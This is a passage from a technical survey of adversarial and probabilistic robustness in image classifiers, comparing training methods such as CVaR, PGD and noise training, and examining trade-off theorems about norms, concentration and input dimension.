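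Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, constructed a family for which tolerance doesn't help. They also considered a "lazy adversary" who draws perturbations uniformly at random from a ball. Even against this adversary, some very simple families are impossible to learn if the learner has to return a member of the family, meaning that no amount of data guarantees a good choice.

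The difficulty comes from the sharp cutoff. In their construction, each classifier already fails on exactly a share ρ of the perturbations around certain inputs, so even a tiny extra region of errors turns a success into a failure. They prove that if the loss instead changes gradually with the share of errors, any family learnable in the ordinary sense can be learned by minimising the loss on the training examples.

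Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, found another flaw. The original loss is computed only from random neighbours of an image, so a classifier can mislabel the image itself without increasing the loss if it labels enough of the neighbours correctly. For example, it could mislabel a thin spike containing the image and still have zero loss. The original method therefore doesn't necessarily lie between ordinary and adversarial training, although it was proposed partly for that purpose. Bungert and colleagues correct this by also counting an image as a failure if the classifier mislabels it without any perturbation.

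The cutoff is hard to optimise in practice, so Robey and colleagues replace it with the average loss over the fraction ρ of perturbations with the highest loss. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and financial analysts use it to measure rare losses. For each training image, the algorithm draws 20 random perturbations, estimates the loss that this fraction exceeds, and adjusts the network to lower the losses above that level. When ρ is 5%, the network trains on roughly the worst of the 20 draws.

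They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using an l-infinity radius of 8/255. In the table, an image passes the noise test if the model correctly labels at least 99% of uniform draws from the cube. DALE is an earlier adversarial training method by the same group.

| Training | No perturbation | PGD | Passes the noise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| random noise | 94.2% | 1.1% | 79.2% |
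| PGD adversarial training | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| DALE | 84.8% | 50.0% | 82.9% |
| probabilistically robust learning | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

The new method had the highest score on the noise test and lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images. It beat DALE by a little under six points, although Robey and colleagues describe the lead as more than six. Against PGD, it did no better than an undefended network.

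The tolerance used in training did not correspond to the tolerance in the test. Robey and colleagues tried training values from 0.01 to 4 and found that larger ones tended to give better results on the noise test. They thought this might be because training was unstable at small values. A value above 1 has no meaning as a share of perturbations, but in the algorithm it lowers the cutoff until every draw counts, which amounts to ordinary training on random noise.

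### Adversarial training against training on noise

In those results, adversarial training beat plain noise training on the noise test, even though it does not train for random noise. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined this more widely, using 229 trained networks that covered 13 training methods, 7 image collections and 10 network architectures. It measured accuracy on unaltered images, under attack and under random noise, along with training time and the gap between training and test results.

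They conclude that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness "for free", while training on random noise gives almost no protection against strong attacks. They suggest there may be little practical need for methods designed specifically for random perturbations.

Their noise scores leave out every image that the network mislabels without noise. This favours adversarially trained networks, which mislabel more unaltered images. Multiplying a score by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of all test images that pass. The next table does this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. An image again passes if the network labels it correctly under at least 99% of uniform draws at a radius of 8/255. The strong-noise column gives the average accuracy at a radius of 0.12, almost four times as large.

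| Training | No noise | AutoAttack | Pass, correctly labelled images only | Pass, all images (calculated) | Strong noise, all images (calculated) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 44.6% | 3 |
| uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 66.4% | 3 |
| CVaR (Robey and colleagues) | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 61.4% | 61 |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 79.5% | 30 |
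| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 98.1% | 85.9% | 82.9% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 160 |

KL-PGD, a variant of adversarial training, looks for the perturbations that most change the network's output, whatever the true label. AT-PR finds several adversarial examples for each image and trains on the one surrounded by the largest region of errors.

The three adversarial methods are clearly ahead among correctly labelled images. Among all images, plain noise training does best at the smaller radius, with 89.4%, and PGD training comes last, behind the undefended network. Under strong noise, the adversarial methods lead by at least 13 points. Adversarial training therefore protects well against noise stronger than that used in training, but someone who expects only weak noise would do better with noise training, which takes a tenth of the computation.

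Zhang and colleagues exclude the images that the network mislabels, to avoid giving it credit for repeating a wrong answer. But Robey and colleagues' measure already compares each noisy copy with the true label, so a consistent mistake counts as a failure. For a user who needs correct answers, the figures for all images are more useful.

The case for adversarial training is even weaker for larger networks. The researchers fine-tuned ViT-Large, a pre-trained vision transformer with 307 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. Without any defence, it labelled 98.5% of unaltered images correctly and averaged about 87% on all images under strong noise. With PGD training, it scored 87.9% and about 86%. With noise training, it reached about 89% under strong noise. However, the undefended and noise-trained versions scored 0% under AutoAttack, compared with 43% for the PGD-trained version.

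CVaR did worse here than in Robey and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy on unaltered images also differs (89.9% against 93.8%), so the training settings probably differed too. The new CVaR network withstood 20-step PGD on 33% of images but did not withstand a Carlini-Wagner attack on any, which suggests that the PGD result overstates its robustness.

The noise scores are estimates rather than certificates, because the benchmark uses only 100 draws per image. An image with a true error rate of 2% has about a 40% chance of producing at most one error in 100 draws, and so passing a test meant for error rates of up to 1%. Averages over 10,000 test images are much more reliable than the result for a single image.

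Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on one kind of noise and tested them on another. Under uniform noise at a radius of 0.12, a network trained on Gaussian noise did better than one trained on uniform noise, labelling 85.3% of the noisy copies correctly compared with 70.5%. Both figures exclude images that the network mislabels without noise.

### When the distribution is unknown

The uniform distribution is often chosen for convenience, and a certificate obtained by sampling from it may not hold even for a very similar distribution. Suppose a tester certifies an error rate below 0.03% for uniform noise in the CIFAR-10 cube, but the real noise is uniform in a cube with 99% of the radius. The smaller cube has only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the larger one's volume, so a classifier could fail everywhere in it except on the image itself and still pass the test, although real classifiers are unlikely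 to behave this way.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; preprint November 2025) replaces the fixed distribution with a set of distributions that the noise might follow, and defines robustness as the lowest probability of a correct answer over that set. This value can't be higher than the probability for any single distribution in the set, or lower than robustness against a worst-case attacker. If the set includes every possible distribution, it includes one that always produces the most damaging perturbation, and the measure becomes ordinary adversarial robustness. Any difference between the two measures therefore comes from restricting the set.

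To search for a bad distribution, the researchers train a mixture of Gaussians to make a fixed classifier fail. The mixture produces low-resolution perturbations, which they enlarge to the size of the image and squeeze into the l-infinity ball. They fit the mixture on training images and count the classifier's errors on test images. In one version the mixture is the same for every image, and in others it depends on the image's true label, its features, or both.

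The next table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with seven Gaussians in each mixture. Each figure is the share of correct answers among images that the network labels correctly without noise.

| Source of the perturbation | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform noise | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| learned, same for all images | 97.5% | 91.1% | 73.3% |
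| learned, depends on the label | 95.6% | 86.5% | 64.9% |
| learned, depends on image features | 98.7% | 95.0% | 84.2% |
| learned, depends on both | 96.8% | 91.0% | 76.3% |
| 10-step PGD | 34.9% | 6.3% | 0.05% |

At 8/255, replacing uniform noise with the worst learned distribution raises the error rate from 0.7% to 13.5%. Even the mixture that ignores the image raises it to 8.9%. The enlarging step may explain part of the increase, because it makes neighbouring pixels change together, whereas independent changes tend to cancel out. PGD is still far more damaging than any learned distribution.

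Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison at 16/255 on twelve network-dataset combinations. Scores ranged from 83.5% to 97.2% under uniform noise and from 52.1% to 86.8% under learned distributions that used both features and labels. Switching from uniform to Gaussian or Laplace noise lowered the score by only two to eight points, so trying a few standard distributions would not have revealed most of the drop.

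The learned figures are too high to serve as guaranteed minimums. In theory, a distribution that can adapt to each image is at least as damaging as one that can't, since it could ignore the extra information. Wang and colleagues prove this and say in their conclusion that the experiments agree. But in the table, the distribution that depends on image features does less damage than the one that is the same for every image. At the largest radius, accuracy is 84.2% with the first and 73.3% with the second. The search evidently missed more damaging distributions. A better search could lower these figures, just as a better attack can lower empirical robustness.

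A tester can still certify the classifier against one learned distribution by fixing that distribution and then drawing fresh samples from it. This gives a valid bound for that distribution, but not for all the others in the set.

### Sensor noise and attackers

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that real inputs come from non-adversarial distributions, and that worst-case definitions are too strong for practical networks to satisfy or for tools to verify. This is a good reason to use random perturbations for a camera in a factory, where nobody is trying to fool the classifier. An engineer can then use sampling to estimate how often the classifier fails, with a known margin of error, for a network of any size.

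The engineer still has to choose a suitable noise distribution and threshold. Rounding errors are close to uniform over a cube, but Wang and colleagues point out that camera noise may be stronger in dark areas and that motion blur depends on an object's speed. A small error probability can also lead to frequent mistakes. At 30 frames per second, an error rate of 0.03% means a mistake about every two minutes if the noise in each frame is independent.

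Wang and colleagues also have in mind unsophisticated attackers who try random noise. Against such attackers, the number of attempts matters as much as the error rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.03%, an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts on the same image succeeds at least once about 95% of the time. A defender would have to limit the attempts or certify a much lower error rate.

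Random noise is the wrong model for an attacker who can use gradients, because such an attacker looks for the rare perturbations that Robey and colleagues chose to tolerate. PGD found such perturbations on nearly every image.

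## Trade-offs proved without the uniform assumption

Volume alone can't show that a defence against one norm is useless against another, but it could still be useless for another reason. Several authors have proved pessimistic results from assumptions about the images, without assuming anything about how adversarial examples are spread inside a ball.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh use a data model that Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues introduced. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

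If d = 3072, α = 4 and p₀ = 95%, then η is 0.072, and a single weak feature has the right sign only 53% of the time. But the errors largely cancel when a classifier adds up all the weak features, so the sum has the right sign more than 99.99% of the time.

Tramèr and Boneh call two kinds of perturbation mutually exclusive if no classifier can do better than chance against them on average. With two classes, this means the error rates under the two attacks average at least one half, the rate a classifier gets by always giving the same answer. (Their printed definition has 1/C for C classes, which matches chance only when C is 2.) They prove in Theorem 1 that, in this model, l-infinity perturbations of size 2η and l1 perturbations of size 2 are mutually exclusive.

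They compare two simple classifiers, one using only the strong feature and the other only the sum of the weak ones. The next table gives their calculated accuracies for the example.

| Classifier | No attack | l-infinity, 0.144 | l1, 2 | l2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| sign of the sum of the weak features | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 97.7% |

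Each classifier withstands one attack and fails almost completely under the other. The theorem extends this trade-off to every classifier, and its proof uses only two fixed attacks. The l-infinity attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η against the label, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The l1 attacker flips the sign of the strong feature.

An input labelled +1 after the l-infinity attack has exactly the same distribution as an input labelled −1 after the l1 attack. In both, the strong feature usually points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. Any answer that is right for one is therefore wrong for the other, so a classifier's accuracies under these two attacks sum to 100%, and stronger attacks can only lower them.

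The l1 attack changes a single value by 2, so its l2 norm is also 2. The theorem therefore also holds for l-infinity and l2, as the last column suggests.

This proof does not use volume, which would suggest the opposite conclusion here. The l1 perturbation that matters spends its whole budget of 2 on x₀, so it lies at a vertex of the l1 ball, far outside the l-infinity cube of radius 0.144. That cube still contains all but less than 10⁻⁹⁶ of the volume of the l1 ball of radius 2, and about 82% of the l2 ball's, so volume alone would suggest that an l-infinity defence covers almost every l1 perturbation.

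The trade-off depends on two assumptions, that the data contain only one strong feature, which an l1 attacker can reverse, and that an l-infinity attacker can reverse everything else. With five independent strong features, a classifier could add them up and be at least 97.7% accurate under either attack. Even with one strong feature, the trade-off depends on the sizes of the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh found other settings in which a nonlinear classifier can withstand l-infinity and l1 attacks separately, but not an attacker who mixes them.

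They also proved a version for rotations and shifts. The features form a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction gives N = 49. A classifier that relies on the strong feature can fail to distinguish it from the noisy features around it. A classifier that ignores those positions has only weak features left, which an l-infinity attacker can reverse. The average error is at least one half minus a term of order 1/√N.

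That term is not negligible at N = 49, so Tramèr and Boneh estimated the limit by simulation, with α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. One classifier had an error rate below 10% against l-infinity attacks, and another did against shifts. But no single classifier could have an average error below about 42.5%.

Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest instead that networks learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the weak features. They did not measure whether photographs fit the model. But in their experiments, protecting against several kinds of perturbation reduced accuracy far less than in the theorem, where it falls to chance, so CIFAR-10 cannot fit the model closely.

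### Two concentric spheres

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, derive a trade-off from the shape of the data. Their two classes lie on concentric spheres. For each norm, they examine the decision axis, the boundary of points equally far from both classes.

In l2, the decision axis is the sphere halfway between the two classes. A point on the l-infinity axis can be found by placing a cube on the pole of the inner sphere and enlarging it until its outer corners touch the outer sphere. The cube's centre is on the axis because it is equally far from both spheres in l-infinity distance. With radii of 1 and 2 in 3,072 dimensions, the l2 axis is 0.5 from the inner sphere, but the l-infinity axis comes within an l2 distance of 0.031 of that sphere. This distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows, so a classifier that learns the l-infinity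 axis becomes easy to fool with l2 perturbations.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that "no single decision boundary can be optimally robust in all norms". But they define robustness as the smallest distance from the data to the boundary, and by that definition their own example has a boundary that is optimal in both norms.

Along the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, the two spheres are only 0.018 apart in l-infinity, so no boundary can guarantee an l-infinity margin above 0.009. The halfway sphere guarantees a margin of 0.009, because changing every coordinate by that amount moves a point an l2 distance of 0.5. The l-infinity axis has a larger margin only at some other points, such as the poles of the inner sphere, where its l-infinity margin is 0.031, compared with 0.020 for the halfway sphere.

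The theorem therefore shows that one way of maximising l-infinity margins can ruin l2 robustness, but not that every l-infinity defence must. In an experiment on such spheres, l-infinity training gave less l2 robustness as the dimension rose. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell expect the two axes to differ for most real data, and cite as evidence an l-infinity-trained MNIST network whose accuracy fell to 35% under l2 attacks. The thresholds that Tramèr and Boneh found in such networks explain that result more directly.

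Another of their theorems is again about volume. They treat the images of a class as a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible inputs. A robust classifier must be right throughout a tube around this surface, while adversarial training covers only balls around the training images. Suppose the surface is a flat 10-dimensional sheet in 3,072 dimensions, with training images on a regular grid just dense enough for their balls to cover the sheet itself. By their formula, the balls fill less than 10⁻¹¹ of the tube's volume.

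They argue that adversarial examples will remain if the classifier behaves arbitrarily outside the balls. Their conclusion depends on that condition, which, like the volume argument, treats everything without a guarantee as unprotected. But trained networks do not behave arbitrarily there, since adversarially trained ones withstand PGD on many test images.

### Theorems about a single norm

Other results with similar names each concern a single norm. Tsipras and colleagues built a model of strong and weak features to show a conflict between ordinary accuracy and robustness. If the strong feature is right 70% of the time, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 2.3% accuracy under l-infinity attacks of size 2η, because it must rely on the weak features.

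*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2019) proves a much more general "strong no free lunch" theorem. Wolpert's theorems average over all possible problems, but this one assumes that the images of each class follow a concentrated distribution, in which any region with a noticeable share of the probability is close to almost all the rest. The formal condition is Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, which bell curves satisfy in any number of dimensions.

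Let σ be the noise level of the class, which for a bell curve is its largest standard deviation in any direction. If a classifier mislabels a share e of the class, the critical l2 size is

σ × √(2 ln(1/e))

Beyond this size, accuracy under attack falls rapidly, and at twice this size it is at most e. For an error rate of 1%, the two sizes are 3.0σ and 6.1σ. The attacker can aim for images that the classifier already gets wrong, and in a concentrated distribution almost every image is near one of them. The theorem gives no limit for a classifier that makes no mistakes.

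For photographs, σ may be too large for the theorem to matter. Suppose the photographs in a class vary in overall brightness with a standard deviation of 0.1. All 3,072 values then move together, so σ is at least 0.1 × √3072 = 5.5. The critical size for a 1% error rate would be about 17, twenty times the l2 budget of 0.83.

Dohmatob also gives an l-infinity version, which divides the critical size by √d. This division is wrong, because an l2 perturbation of length r may put most of its length on a few values and so need not fit into a cube of radius r/√d. The version would imply that, with a 1% error rate on inputs of 3,072 values, an attacker who may change every value by up to 0.11σ can reduce accuracy to 1% or less.

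The formula fails for a classifier that uses only one colour value. If the class follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction, an l-infinity change of 0.11σ might lower such a classifier's accuracy on that class only from 99% to 98.7%. The formula is roughly right for classifiers that spread their weights over many values, which is also what lets an l-infinity defence protect against l2 attacks.

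Dohmatob's only test on real data used a small convolutional network that got 98% of MNIST digits right. As the attack's l-infinity radius grew, the network's accuracy fell slowly and then steeply, as the theorem predicts. But an undefended network fails under strong attacks whether or not its data are concentrated, so the result does not test the theorem's premise that they are. Dohmatob acknowledges that the observation needs more extensive study.

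Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, start from a different premise, which also covers classifiers that make no mistakes. They assume that the images of a class are not packed too densely into the cube of all possible images. Let U be the highest density of the class, relative to an even spread over that cube. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to the class, then the share of the class that it either mislabels or leaves within an l2 distance ε of an error is at least

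1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The published statement has a typo, 2π in the exponent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects it using the proof.

If the images filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and at least 97.8% of them would be mislabelled or vulnerable at ε = 0.83. But the bound drops to zero once U reaches about 45. If six of the 3,072 colour values never exceed 0.5, and the images are otherwise evenly spread, U is 64. So the theorem gives no useful bound for an l2 budget of 0.83 unless the images look almost like random static.

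The bound is weaker still for l-infinity, and at a radius of 0.031 it is below zero even for U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets come close to the bound, so its weakness isn't only due to their proof.

They also list ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion, such as very high densities or a classifier that can answer "don't know". An attacker could still make that classifier useless by pushing images into the "don't know" region.

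For language models, *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the possible prompts form a connected space, no continuous input filter can both leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every output safe.

### Are real images concentrated?

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether concentration could explain why real classifiers are vulnerable. They searched for a region that contains a given share of the images but has few other images within the attacker's reach. A classifier that made errors only in this region would have a low error rate under attack.

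For l-infinity, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. For l2, they built the error region from balls. The table compares the regions they found with published networks.

| Images and radius | Share in the error region | Share in or within reach of it | Network's error, no attack | Network's error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
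| MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, l2 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On CIFAR-10, concentration does not explain the network's 53% error rate, because an error region of similar size could leave only 29% of images vulnerable. The gap is larger for l2, where a region containing 5.1% of the CIFAR-10 images contained only 6.6% when expanded by a radius of 0.98. The l2-trained network of Araujo and colleagues failed on 48% of images at the smaller radius of 0.83.

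Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the only cause of adversarial examples. But they found only possible error regions, and learning a classifier whose errors fall in those regions might be very difficult or even infeasible. They also treated each norm separately, so their results don't show that one classifier could do well under both.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked the density premise of Shafahi and colleagues on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images. For each class, they measured the volume of a box containing all the images and aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. For the seeds at 32 × 32 pixels (again 3,072 values), the average result corresponds to a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. If a class stays inside such a box, its U is at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷, so the theorem predicts nothing at realistic attack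 sizes.

The exact volumes are uncertain because the researchers flipped, cropped and filtered the original images to produce at least 30,000 per class. They did this because a box has zero volume if there are fewer images than dimensions. Still, the result is so far from the limit of 45 that the premise almost certainly fails for these images.

That doesn't make robust classification possible. Pal and colleagues proved in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class occupies a volume that shrinks exponentially with dimension. The boxes suggest that real images meet this condition. Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition also requires the classes to be well separated, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for real images.

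### Does higher resolution make attacks easier?

A common explanation for adversarial examples is that images have too many dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by replacing each MNIST pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the l2 perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier becomes b times as large. The image's l2 norm also becomes b times as large, so attacks are neither easier nor harder relative to the size of the image.

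Adversarially trained networks followed this rule closely at 28, 56 and 112 pixels per side. CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable than networks trained on MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, although both sets of images have about 3,100 dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 images.

Real high-resolution images contain new detail, not just repeated pixels, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started with large images and shrank them to several sizes. At each size, they trained 16 combinations of network and defence and attacked them with gradient steps. They recorded the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this change was 6 to 23 times smaller at 400 × 400 pixels than at 64 × 64.

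They conclude that attacks become easier as dimension increases. Whether they do depends on how the size of a perturbation is measured, because a larger image has more values to change. The l2 length is the root-mean-square change per value multiplied by the square root of the number of values.

| Images | l2 length, 64 × 64 | l2 length, 400 × 400 | Growth in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| vegetable seeds | 2.9 | 4.6 | 1.6 times |
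| food | 2.0 | 5.2 | 2.6 times |
| AI-generated images | 0.93 | 1.2 | 1.3 times |

The attacker needs a longer perturbation at the higher resolution, so these networks would be harder to fool with a fixed l2 budget. But the length grows by much less than the factor of 6.25 that Shafahi and colleagues' rule gives for repeated pixels, so the change to each pixel becomes less visible. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the design of the networks.
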